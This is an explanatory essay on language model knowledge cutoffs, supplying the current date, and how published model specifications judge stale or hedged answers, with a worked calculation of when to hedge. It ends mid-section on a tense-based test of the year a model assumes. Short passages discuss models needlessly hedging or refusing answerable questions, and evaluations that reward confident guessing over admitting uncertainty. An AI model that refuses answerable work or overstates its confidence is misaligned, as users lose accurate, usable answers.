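# Knowledge cutoffs and unknown dates: why language models break rules that require accurate answers

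## Why a language model does not know what day it is

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of existing text, called its training data, which stops at some date. That date is the model's knowledge cutoff. If the data stops in June 2026, the model has no information about what happened in an election in September 2026, and it cannot tell on its own that September 2026 has passed.

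Some developers publish specifications, which are documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both call for accurate answers that do not mislead. An answer that breaks such a rule is a specification violation even if the model could not have avoided it, so a model can violate its specification by repeating a fact that went out of date after its cutoff.

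### From training text to a product in use

Developers build an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large collection of web pages, books and other documents. This produces a base model, which can continue a document convincingly but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, for instance by having it imitate good answers and by rewarding the answers that graders prefer. Anthropic (2026), the company behind Claude, reports that it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large and diverse datasets, then did substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant that fits the values in the company's constitution.

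Both stages adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine which fragment it predicts. The developer freezes these numbers when training ends. A model that answers a question two years after its release still uses the same numbers, and its conversations in between have not changed them.

Post-training and testing take time, so a model's knowledge is already out of date at release, and customers then use the model for a year or more. Claude Fable 5.1 is typical. Anthropic's technical page for developers, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists a cutoff of June 2026, a release date of 1 September 2026 and a retirement date no sooner than 1 September 2027. The model's knowledge was two months old at release and will be at least fourteen months old at retirement.

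Two months is a short gap by current standards. The dates for the other models below come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5*; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*; AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* (AWS is Amazon's cloud business, which also sells access to the model); and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). The stated cutoff is the one the developer publishes.

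| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Age of its knowledge at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months |

AWS will offer GPT-6 Astra until at least 8 September 2027, and Anthropic will offer Fable 5 until at least 9 June 2027. By then, each model's knowledge will be more than sixteen months old. Older models also stay on sale alongside new ones. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic's comparison of its current models still included Claude Haiku 4.5, with a cutoff of February 2025, eighteen months earlier. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, whose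 data ends in August 2023.

These dates are inexact. Anthropic lists February 2025 as the "reliable" cutoff of Haiku 4.5, the date through which its knowledge is most extensive, and July 2025 as the end of its training data. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge of some domains may stop at January 2025, fourteen months before its stated cutoff. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from the American research institute Ai2, reports that a model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it actually knows a given subject, is often earlier than the stated one.

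### How the date gets in

A language model has no equivalent of the small circuit that keeps time in a phone or laptop even when the device is off. It takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next fragment, and the same text produces the same probabilities whatever the year.

A model asked for the year without any help will usually still give one, because some years are more likely than others in its training text. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave ten differently worded prompts to OLMo 2, a family of publicly downloadable models with training data up to 2023. The base models gave scattered years, with averages between 2011 and 2016. After the first step of post-training, the answer to every prompt was 2023. Post-training had given the model a definite but fixed year, so the same model file will still produce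 2023 in 2026 and after.

A language model depends on its input for the real date. The date usually comes in the system message (Anthropic calls it the "system prompt"), a text from the developer or operator that the model reads before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. Putting today's date there, often together with the stated cutoff, is called date injection. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the system message for Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's apps. It gives the end of June 2026 as the reliable cutoff and has a slot that software fills with the current date and time. It also includes an instruction for the model to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to somebody from the current date.

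The user can also supply the date, by typing it or pasting in a document that includes one. A tool can too, such as a small program that reads the computer's clock. Retrieval means fetching documents, usually by web search, and giving them to the model while it answers. It is the main way to give a model recent facts without training a new one, and the pages it brings back may also have recent dates on them.

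### Recent facts, today's date, and knowing that one is behind

A language model may lack recent facts, not know the date, and not realize that its facts are old. These are separate problems that need different fixes. A sailor who comes home after six months without news has only the first problem. The sailor knows the date and knows that things may have changed, and so asks who won the election before talking about the government.

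A model can be given recent facts without retraining. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of American export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Claude Opus 5, an older model with a cutoff of May 2026, was told about these events in the system message that Anthropic published for it on 9 November 2026. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) also tells the model that it knows of them "only from this notice" and that the situation may have changed since. This works for one episode that the company expected users to ask about, but nobody can write such a notice for everything that has happened since May.

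Today's date is much easier to supply, since it takes only one line of text. But a model can't work out how old its information is from today's date alone. That age is the time between the cutoff and today, and the model may be wrong about its own cutoff. This is why the Fable 5.1 message includes both dates.

A model can treat its knowledge as probably out of date without knowing the date. People use models months or years after the training data ends, and a developer can train a model to assume this, though the model still could not tell how old its knowledge is. A model may also have the correct date in its system message and still answer as if its training data were current. Experiments are needed to determine whether models infer that their knowledge is old when they have the information to do so.

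### One question, four cases

Suppose a model's training data ends in June 2026, when a country's prime minister is named Adams. In December 2026, a user asks, "Who is the prime minister?" The model cannot search.

In the first case, Adams is still in office and the model has not been told the date. It answers "Adams" without qualification, and it is right.

Now suppose that Adams resigned in September, a rival named Brown took over, and the model again has no date. The question and the parameters are identical to those in the first case, so the model answers "Adams" again. This time the answer is stale, meaning that it was correct at some earlier time and the model presents it as correct now. A more capable model couldn't tell the two situations apart either, because its input would be the same in both.

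Now suppose that Adams is still in office and the system message gives the date as December 2026. The model can calculate that six months have passed since its cutoff. It cannot determine whether Adams is still prime minister, but it can say that Adams held the office as of June 2026 and that the user should check. Giving an answer while saying that it may be wrong or out of date is called hedging. The hedged answer is true, though slightly less convenient than the name alone.

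In the last case, the model has the date and Brown is in office. The input is the same as in the previous case, so the model hedges in the same words. It does not name Brown, but it tells the user nothing false and gives them a reason to look further.

The model can use the date to work out how long a fact has had to change, but not whether it has changed. That is enough to choose an answer that works either way, and to judge how much to hedge. After six months, the model has no reason to hedge about the capital of France. It has some reason to hedge about a prime minister, and much more reason after three years. Only retrieval, or a user who mentions the resignation, can correct the model's answer from "Adams" to "Brown".

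A model that isn't told the date could still hedge its answers, because people always use it after its cutoff. But it would not know whether two months or three years had passed since then.

### Where nobody may supply the date

Which of the four cases applies depends partly on where the user types the question. A chat product, such as the Claude or Gemini app, consists of a model plus whatever the company adds: a system message, often a search tool, and sometimes a record of past conversations. These additions can make the product seem up to date. *Temporal Context Injection* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, points out that the underlying model has the same cutoff as the version programmers use.

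Anthropic publishes some of the system prompts it gives Claude. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* said that the company's website and mobile apps give Claude up-to-date information, such as the current date, at the start of every conversation. By late November, the company had reworded the page, which now gives current models and products as the example. The page adds that Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt for each current model, used in some of the chats with search off, and that chats with search use other versions. Both wordings of the page say that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API.

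Other companies' software sends text to a model and gets text back through an API, or application programming interface. A hospital's appointment assistant or a shop's help desk may well run on one. When a model is used through an API, the operator decides whether to include a system message and what it says. OpenAI lists web search among the tools that GPT-6 Astra supports, so the operator also decides whether to attach it. Gemini 3.8 Flash is available both in Google's app and through its API, so two people can ask the same model the same question on the same afternoon, and the model may have the date in only one of those conversations.

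Developers do not always realise that they have to supply the date. In *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a programmer whose software had to tell past events from future ones asked whether the API adds the date automatically. The first person to reply wrote, "I think they don't." In another thread, *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*, a user who had been getting outdated search results reported asking who won the 2025 Super Bowl and getting the reply that the game had not happened yet. It took place in February 2025, before Google released the model. One participant advised putting the current date and time in the system instructions.

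A small test by another developer supports that advice. In *importance of time information in gemini and current time handling*, tanaikech (2025) asked Gemini through the API where it gets the date. Gemini's reply was that it had no built-in clock and did not know what day it was. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, because it is also text the model has learned to produce. The more useful finding is that Gemini used the correct date once the developer supplied it.

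A downloaded model may have no operator apart from the person who runs it. Researchers, firms and hobbyists copy the parameters of open models such as Llama or OLMo onto their own machines and start them with whatever text they like, which may be only the question. No company can retire these copies. Llama 3.1, one of the models van Adrichem and colleagues used, has training data up to December 2023. A copy saved at its release still runs, and its knowledge is now three years old.

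## What published specifications ask when information may be out of date

The stale answer "Adams" breaks a rule that facts must be correct. It does not break a rule against lying, because the model has no information that Adams resigned. Developers have written both kinds of rule, along with rules about how sure a model should sound.

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish specifications, with little independent guidance on how to write them. OpenAI's Model Spec is the most useful for this question because it identifies outdated information as a problem and gives worked examples that include dates. The edition dated 27 October 2025 covers the subject in four passages (OpenAI, 2025), and OpenAI has revised the document at least three times since.

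### Lying and being wrong

In the first passage, a section called "Do not lie", OpenAI tells the model not to mislead anyone, either through "intentionally untrue statements" or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Both require intent, so a model that doesn't know the date and has no news since June has done neither when it answers "Adams" in December.

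In the same section, OpenAI also wants the model to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, especially about "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". Many users would be surprised to learn that an assistant's information about the government is fourteen months old, so a model that doesn't mention its cutoff can fall short of this section without lying. The case against the model is stronger if its system message contains both today's date and the cutoff, because it then has the relevant facts and leaves them out. Calling that a lie of omission would still require evidence that the omission was deliberate, and an unqualified answer is not enough.

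The strictest sentence is in a different section, on avoiding errors: "The assistant should ensure that all factual claims about the world are correct." It contains no condition about intent or what the model could have known. OpenAI then says that a model that lacks confidence can use a tool to find out more, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer.

A model can hedge whenever it is unsure and still fall short of what OpenAI asks, because those options apply only when it lacks confidence. If it is confident about Adams, it has no reason to search or hedge, but its claims must still be correct.

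OpenAI makes an exception when a reasonable user would not expect the truth, such as in fiction and role play. A novel set in June 2026 can have a Prime Minister Adams, but someone who simply asks who the prime minister is expects a true answer.

Under the Model Spec's "chain of command", OpenAI's system for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict, a model may ignore an instruction that is beyond its capabilities if it says so explicitly. The sections of the Model Spec also count as instructions. On this reading, a model without search should tell the user that it cannot ensure its claim about today's prime minister is correct. This is sensible, but the model first has to detect that it has reached a limit.

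### When to sound unsure

In the section "Express uncertainty", OpenAI lists several causes of uncertainty, including outdated information "due to the model's knowledge cutoff or rapidly changing circumstances". As a rule of thumb, the model should mention its uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. It should also consider how unsure it is and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. Someone about to book a flight relying on a visa rule should hear that the rule may have changed. OpenAI prefers ordinary phrases to percentages, such as "If my information is up to date".

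"Express uncertainty" has less authority than the other two sections. OpenAI assigns each section a level, which determines how easily users and the companies that build on the model can override it. "Do not lie" and the section on errors are at the "user" level, so only an explicit instruction can override them. "Express uncertainty" is a "guideline", which context alone can override. If a shop instructs its help desk model to keep every reply to a few words, the model may reasonably drop its hedges and reply only "Adams", but the answer must still be right.

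The fourth passage ranks outcomes. The order below is OpenAI's, and the replies illustrate it with the prime minister example.

| Outcome, best to worst | Reply to "Who is the prime minister?" |
|---|---|
| Confident right answer | "Adams", while Adams is in office |
| Hedged right answer | "I think it's Adams", while Adams is in office |
| No answer | "I don't know" |
| Hedged wrong answer | "I think it's Adams", after Brown has taken over |
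| Confident wrong answer | "Adams", after Brown has taken over |

Hedging lowers a reply one place in OpenAI's ranking if the information hasn't changed and raises it one place if it has. OpenAI does not state how much better each place is than the next, so the ranking alone doesn't show how likely a change must be before hedging is worthwhile.

The ranking also places silence above a hedged wrong answer, which makes dated replies hard to rank. Suppose the prime minister has changed since June 2026 and the model replies, "As of June 2026, the prime minister was Adams." This is correct about June 2026, so it satisfies the demand for correct claims. But if it is judged as an answer to the user's question, it is a hedged wrong answer and belongs in fourth place, below "I don't know". It seems fairer to judge it as a statement about June, because the date is part of the sentence and shows the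 user where the model's information ends. A grader who checks only the name would still mark it wrong.

### Population figures, baseball players and hashes

OpenAI illustrates its rules with short exchanges, most of which include a compliant reply and a violation. In one, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. In the compliant reply, the model searches the web and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 as of 8 January 2025. In the violation, it answers that the population is "currently 6,109,644, according to the 2022 national census". OpenAI comments on the violation, "Knowledge is likely out of date".

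The violating reply includes a year, but the word "currently" turns a census result into a claim about the present. The statement "The 2022 census counted 6,109,644 people" would stay true as the population changed.

However, the figure found by the search is not necessarily more accurate just because it is newer. It is about 863,000 people, or 14%, higher than the census count, and Paraguay's population would have had to grow by more than 4% a year to rise that much between the census and January 2025. Most of the difference probably comes from the sources, since the newer figure is Worldometer's elaboration of United Nations data rather than a census count. The compliant reply also gives its estimate as an exact number of people, although in the same section OpenAI advises using round numbers for uncertain quantities.

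OpenAI's guidance on ambiguous requests includes a second example, about a sports roster. A user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", a name shared by teams in San Francisco, New York and Tokyo. The model may ask which team the user means. If it remembers that the user is a San Francisco fan, it may instead list that team's players "As of August 2023". OpenAI treats listing the same team with the same date as a violation when the model has no such memory, because the model guessed the team.

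Here OpenAI accepts a roster dated more than two years before the edition it appears in. This suggests that a dated answer from memory can be acceptable, but the evidence is weak because the example is meant to teach something else. Baseball rosters change constantly, so a list from August 2023 would be little use to a fan who wants to know who is playing this week, even if the model dated it accurately.

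Two other examples show how OpenAI treats hedged mistakes. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text. A model may have learned the hash of a common word like "hello" from programming tutorials, but when a user asks for the hash of "gremlin", OpenAI wants the model to say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash is a violation even if the model says "I believe it's" first, and it is worse without that qualification. On a hard mathematics problem, by contrast, a wrong solution is only a minor issue if the model points out an assumption it could not confirm, but answering "This question is too hard for me" is a violation.

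A hedge therefore does not always excuse a wrong answer, and a refusal is not always safe. The two examples seem to differ in how much the user can learn from the hedge. A stated assumption shows the user where the answer might fail, while "I believe" gives them nothing to check. "As of June 2026" is closer to a stated assumption, so a hedge with a date is better than "I think it's Adams."

### The revisions of August and October 2026

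According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the 18 August 2026 edition added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". It also clarified how models should handle questions that assume something false or unsupported.

A knowledge cutoff is one of a model's plainest limits, and it makes false premises hard to recognise. For example, a user might ask, "What has Prime Minister Brown promised since September?" This would look like a mistake to a model whose data ends in June. The October 2025 edition already encouraged models to correct factual inaccuracies gently, but a model that did so here would be correcting a user who was right. Gemini made a similar mistake when a user asked about the 2025 Super Bowl. Before rejecting a premise, a model should consider whether the event could have happened after its cutoff.

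On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced the August edition of its Model Spec with one reorganised around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value, care, includes doing work that people can rely on. The new edition also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

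Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line and, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. Users can still override user-level principles only by explicit instruction, and guidelines are still weak defaults. Individual sentences may have changed, however. News reports of the revision mention no change to the demand for correct factual claims, but a short report could easily leave one out. The October 2025 wording is therefore evidence of how OpenAI has approached the problem, but it may not be the text now in force.

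Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older Paraguay example has a similar weakness, because the model could search and so the right course was easy to see. An example in which the model had neither a search tool nor today's date would be more useful, since many models that companies run through an API have neither.

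### Anthropic's constitution and other documents

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the document as an account of Claude's intended values and behaviour, with the reasons behind them, and as a crucial part of training. Under the constitution, Claude should not lie to or deceive people, and it should be calibrated, which means sounding only as sure as it has reason to be.

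Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. This difference affects how one judges an outdated answer. A person who sincerely repeats old news is mistaken but not dishonest, so someone judging their character would normally excuse them. Calibration requires more than sincerity. If Claude knows that three years have passed since its cutoff and still names a prime minister without qualification, it is more confident than its evidence justifies, even though it doesn't intend to deceive.

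Anthropic gives more specific advice about dates in system messages, such as the one for Claude Fable 5.1. Companies that use Claude through the API do not get these messages.

Microsoft also published a rulebook for its AI in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Intent, confidence and the world

These rules differ in what a grader would need to know in order to apply them.

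| What the rule is about | What the grader needs to know | Example from the Model Spec of October 2025 | Does a sincere stale answer break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the model meant to mislead | No intentionally untrue statements | No |
| Confidence | How sure the model had reason to be | Express uncertainty about outdated information | Sometimes |
| The world | What is true today | All factual claims must be correct | Yes |

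"Sincere" here means only that the model gives the answer its training supports, without aiming to create a false belief. Such an answer follows every rule about intent, however old the information is. Even if a developer trained a model never to deceive anyone, it could still name Adams in December.

Whether a model breaks a rule about confidence depends on the subject and on the information the model has. Suppose a model has the current date and its cutoff, which are three years apart. If it names a country's prime minister without a hedge, it breaks the rule, because the government could easily have changed in that time. If the user instead asks for the country's capital, and the government unexpectedly moved it last month, the model's answer is wrong, but its confidence was reasonable because countries rarely move their capitals.

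The hardest case is a model that isn't given the current date. It still had some reason to hedge about the prime minister, but how much is debatable.

OpenAI's phrase "the assistant's uncertainty" is also ambiguous. It could mean the uncertainty the model actually has, but then a badly overconfident model would comply by sounding as sure as it is. It makes more sense to read the phrase as the uncertainty the model should have, given its input and what it learned in training. OpenAI's comment on the Paraguay example supports this reading. The violating reply expresses no doubt, and OpenAI marks it down because the knowledge was likely to be out of date.

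An outdated answer always breaks a rule that requires claims about the world to be true, because it presents as current something that is no longer correct. The reply "Adams" follows the rule on Adams's last day in office and breaks it once Brown takes over, even though the model hasn't changed.

A wrong answer breaks a rule that requires accuracy even if the model had no way of knowing it was wrong, because the user is equally misinformed either way. Counting this as a violation may seem unfair, and a rule that a model is unable to follow gives it little guidance. But the rule covers only whether the answer is accurate, and whether the model was at fault is a separate question.

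### Specifications as targets

A developer can reply that a specification is a target and not a guarantee. Anthropic cautions that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI writes that the Model Spec partly describes its models and partly sets a target for them, usually about zero to three months ahead. Constantin reports that in October OpenAI still said its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

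This is a good answer to anyone who thinks OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would never be wrong, but it does not show that a stale answer complies. OpenAI still treats missed targets as informative. It argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and it uses the Model Spec to design tests and diagnose incidents. It also reports that compliance scores for its later GPT-5 models cluster in the mid-to-high 80s.

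OpenAI's explanation of why its models fall short does not fit stale answers very well. OpenAI gives four reasons:

- Training may lag behind changes to the document.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.
- No training can cover every situation that arises in real use.
- A model may carry over what it learned to new situations in ways that the developer did not intend.

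The four reasons do not include a lack of current information. The last one could explain why a model that has the date fails to hedge, because the model may have learned to hedge in some settings and not in others. More training could help with that. But none of the four explains why a model without search gets the new prime minister's name wrong. "Who is the prime minister?" is too ordinary a question for training to have missed, and a model could follow every other rule perfectly and still lack the name.

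The time frame does not fit either, because a developer should be able to expect to reach a target set up to three months ahead. A newer model would know about Brown, but its knowledge would go out of date too. Unlike with a rule about confidence, training cannot keep a model close to a rule that requires accurate answers about the world, because the model falls short again whenever its knowledge goes out of date.

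OpenAI comes closest to the problem when it discusses limited context. It says a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation, what the user intends or how they will use the answer. Today's date is another thing the model can't observe unless someone supplies it. OpenAI also stresses that the Model Spec describes the model, not the entire product. But how well a model follows the rule to give correct facts depends heavily on the product, because the operator decides whether to include the date and a search tool. OpenAI can write the rule and train the model, but if a hospital runs the model without the date or a search tool, some violations are unavoidable.

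## A calculation of when a model should hedge

To apply OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, a model also needs the probability that the fact has changed and a measure of how much worse each outcome is than the next. It can then calculate whether to answer plainly, hedge or decline.

### The chance that a fact still holds

Suppose an office changes hands once every four years on average, so its rate of change, r, is 0.25 per year. If a change is equally likely at any moment, the chance that the person in office at the cutoff is still there t years later is exp(-rt), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power -rt.

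A rough explanation divides the year into twelve months, each with about a 2.1% chance that the office changes hands. The chance that the officeholder stays through all twelve is 0.979 to the twelfth power, or about 0.78. Using days instead of months barely changes the result.

Prime Minister Adams, who was in office at the model's June 2026 cutoff, has an 88% chance of still being in office after six months, 78% after one year and 61% after two.

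These figures assume that the model was right about Adams in June 2026. If it was only 90% sure then, the chances fall to 79% after six months and 70% after a year. They also cover only one fact. If 20 cabinet ministers each had the same rate of change, independently of one another, a list of all 20 would have only an 8% chance of still being right after six months. Real ministers often leave together when a government falls, so the true chance is higher, but a list still goes out of date faster than any one name on it.

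### From chances to answers

In this calculation, a confident right answer scores 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer -0.4 and a confident wrong answer -1. The ranking is OpenAI's, but the numbers are illustrative and don't appear in any specification.

If p is the chance that the fact still holds, the average scores are:

- Confident answer: p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1
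- Hedged answer: 0.8p - 0.4(1 - p) = 1.2p - 0.4
- No answer: 0

The first two scores are equal when p is 75%, and the last two are equal when p is 33%. The model should therefore answer confidently above 75%, hedge between 33% and 75%, and decline below 33%.

For an office with r = 0.25, the chance drops to 75% about 14 months after the cutoff. A model that knows the date can name Adams without hedging in December 2026, when its knowledge is six months old, but should hedge in June 2028, when its knowledge is two years old.

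If the model has no date and its knowledge is equally likely to be any age between six months and two years, the chance that Adams is still in office averages 74%. That is just under the threshold, so the model should hedge every time. It will hedge even in December 2026, when a plain answer would have scored better.

Hedging every time scores an average of 0.483 points over this period. A model given the date can answer plainly for the first eight months and hedge for the rest, which scores 0.505. The gain is small because plain and hedged answers score almost the same when the chance is near 75%. The model can also tell the user that its information is two years old, which is more useful than a general warning, but the scores don't include this benefit.

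### When a wrong answer costs more

OpenAI asks for more caution when a mistake could do serious harm. The table shows the effect of multiplying both penalties for wrong answers by the same number. The last two columns apply to an office with r = 0.25.

| Penalties | Answer plainly above | Decline below | Start hedging after | Start declining after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 75% | 33% | 14 months | 53 months |
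| Doubled | 86% | 50% | 7 months | 33 months |
| Five times | 94% | 71% | 3 months | 16 months |
| Ten times | 97% | 83% | 7 weeks | 9 months |

If penalties were five times as high, Claude Fable 5.2 should always hedge when it names the officeholder, because its knowledge was already four months old at release.

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model does best to answer without hedging, however unlikely the answer is to be right. Some tests create this incentive by counting only right answers. The essay *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* quotes OpenAI's explanation that models state falsehoods because "standard training and evaluation procedures reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty".

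Anthropic scores one of its tests differently, by weighing right answers against wrong ones. According to its *Transparency Hub* (2026), the company asked its models factual questions on 41 subjects without letting them search, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored better overall than Claude Sonnet 5, with more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones. A heavy enough penalty for wrong answers would have reversed that order.

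### Would the model hedge everything?

A natural objection is that every model's knowledge is out of date, so a model that followed this advice would attach a warning to every answer. Users would get less from each reply and soon stop reading the warnings. OpenAI also treats needless hedging as a fault. The April edition of its *Model Spec* (2025) labels a reply as having "minor issues" if it gives the correct and widely published hash of "hello" but begins "If I remember correctly". The October edition (OpenAI, 2025) warns against "excessive qualifications", though it is discussing moral questions on which there is no real dispute.

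But with the original values, a model should hedge only if a fact typically lasts less than about three and a half times the age of the model's knowledge. That limit is about three and a half years when the knowledge is one year old and seven years when it is two years old. A country's capital usually stays the same for far longer, and the winner of a past World Cup never changes, so the model can state both without hedging.

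Giving a model the date also reduces hedging, so people who find hedges annoying have a good reason to provide it. If the date shows that a model's information is six months old, the model can state plainly anything that typically stays true for more than 21 months. It would hedge about many of the same facts if it had to allow for two years.

The objection does hold for vague hedges. On this scale, hedging a right answer removes a fifth of its value, so a hedge is worth including only if it prevents more than a fifth of the harm from a wrong answer. "As of June 2026" may do that by prompting the user to check. "I think it's Adams" may not, and if it doesn't, the model would do better to answer plainly or decline.

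The thresholds also depend on how a grader treats a dated reply. Suppose the grader accepts "As of June 2026, the prime minister was Adams" as a true statement about June, and gives it 0 instead of -0.4 if Brown has since taken over. The model should then hedge whenever the chance that Adams is still in office is below 83%, and it never needs to decline.

### Elections, deaths and drug approvals

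A constant rate implies that the chance of a change doesn't depend on how long Adams has been in office. This is wrong for offices with fixed terms, where most changes happen on dates known years in advance.

For example, a president who cannot run again might have a term that ends on 30 September 2027, 15 months after the model's cutoff. Leaving aside death and resignation, the chance that the president is still in office is 100% until that day and zero afterwards. The constant-rate formula gives about 73% both just before and just after that day, so a model that relied on it would hedge both times. With today's date and the length of the term, a model can name the president without hedging through September. In October, it can answer that the term has ended and that it has no information about who took over.

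Knowing the date helps the model much more here. If the model knows only that its knowledge is between six months and two years old, there is a 50% chance that the president is still in office, so it should hedge, which scores 0.2 points on average. If it knows the date, it scores 1 point in the first half of the period and 0 in the second, an average of 0.5. The gain of 0.3 is about 13 times the gain for an office that changes at a constant rate.

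Many offices fall between these two cases. If a president can run for another term, the chance that they are still in office drops on the changeover date to the probability of re-election. A prime minister may lose a scheduled election or resign on any day before it.

Deaths and drug approvals do not follow a calendar that a model could have learned in training. A model can judge that a 90-year-old is more likely to die in the next year than a 40-year-old, or that a disease with many drugs in late trials may soon have a new treatment, but it cannot tell when these events will happen. A constant rate is therefore a reasonable first approximation for facts like these.

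### Real rates and real gaps

The rate of 0.25 is realistic for questions whose answers change. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) used 322 date-dependent questions from real web searches. Between 2018 and 2021, 157 of the answers changed, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.22 per year. The rate for all questions people ask would be lower, because many have answers that never change. The 0.22 rate is also an average over facts that last from months to decades, so a model that applied it to every question would hedge too much on some and too little on others.

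Zhang and Choi also tested whether confidence thresholds stay reliable over time. They took two question-answering systems trained on answers from 2018 and set each to reply only when its confidence was above a threshold, chosen so that 55% of its replies would be right. With the same thresholds in 2021, only 27% of one system's replies and 22% of the other's were right. Both systems are far weaker than current models, so the exact figures may not carry over, but any threshold that ignores the age of the model's knowledge has the same weakness.

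Zhang and Choi's remedy was to train a second model to predict how long each fact would last, and to lower the system's confidence when its knowledge was older than that. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 50–60%, although only 65% of the predictions came within three years of the true duration. They also left out the date on which each answer first became true, which matters a great deal for fixed terms. The method needs the date of the question to work out how old the knowledge is.

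Models stay in use long enough for this to matter. The table combines training data end dates from Anthropic and OpenAI's *GPT-4o* with retirement dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent list. The last column gives the chance, with r = 0.25, that the person who held an office when the training data ended still holds it.

| Model | Knowledge ends | Retirement from the API | Age of knowledge by then | Chance |
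|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 16 months | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 17 months | 70% |
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | 5 January 2026 | 28 months | 56% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 14 January 2027 | 39 months | 44% |

All four are past the 14-month point by the time they are retired. The newer models whose knowledge was two to five months old at release started with chances of 90% to 96%. So the right policy for the same question changes while a model is on sale.

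The longest gap is also in the API, where the date is most likely to be missing. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but made no change to the API at that time.

### Why a model guesses too early a date

When a model has to guess the date, it tends to guess too early, for two reasons.

The first is that training data contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. People write about an event for years, in reviews, court records and histories, so only a small part of what they will write about those months exists by the cutoff. Older pages also stay online, so even a recent copy of the web includes outdated ones (Ai2, 2025). Van Adrichem and colleagues counted the years mentioned in the pretraining data for OLMo 2, which ran to 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second.

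Coverage is also uneven. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) argues that the effective cutoff differs between the sources in a model's training data.

The second reason is that people use the model long after its training data ends, so even a model that identified its cutoff exactly would be wrong if it took that to be today's date.

A model that guesses a date too early can make opposite mistakes, depending on which date it gets wrong. If it assumes that today is close to its cutoff, it will answer plainly when it should hedge. If it has today's date but places its own cutoff too early, it will hedge too much. For example, a model with ten-month-old knowledge that places its cutoff a year too early would put the chance that Adams is still in office at 63% instead of 81%, and would hedge unnecessarily.

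On the illustrative scale, a model loses 0.2 points for hedging a right answer and 0.6 for failing to hedge a wrong one. A model that doesn't know the date should therefore estimate it by adding something like a year to the latest period it knows well. The extra time allows for thin coverage of the final months of its training data, the wait before release and the time in service.

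## Laboratory tests of whether models know the year and their own cutoff

A model can estimate today's date by adding a year to its knowledge cutoff only if it can roughly estimate that cutoff. Researchers have tested whether models can do this in controlled experiments, usually without giving them the date or a search tool.

### The year implied by a verb

Somebody writing in 2026 would say "In 1990 there was" but "In 2040 there will be", so the verb shows roughly when the writer lives. In their study of OLMo 2 and other open models, van Adrichem and colleagues used this to find the year that a model treats as the present, without asking for it. For each year from 1950 to 2050, they gave a base model the words "In [year] there" and recorded the probabilities of five possible next words. The implied present is the first year for which

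P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

After "In 1990 there", the past forms are much more likely, so the left side is larger. As the year increases, the right side eventually becomes larger. Present and future forms are counted together because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2028 there is an election". The comparison leaves little out because the five words make up more than 90% of each model's predictions on average.

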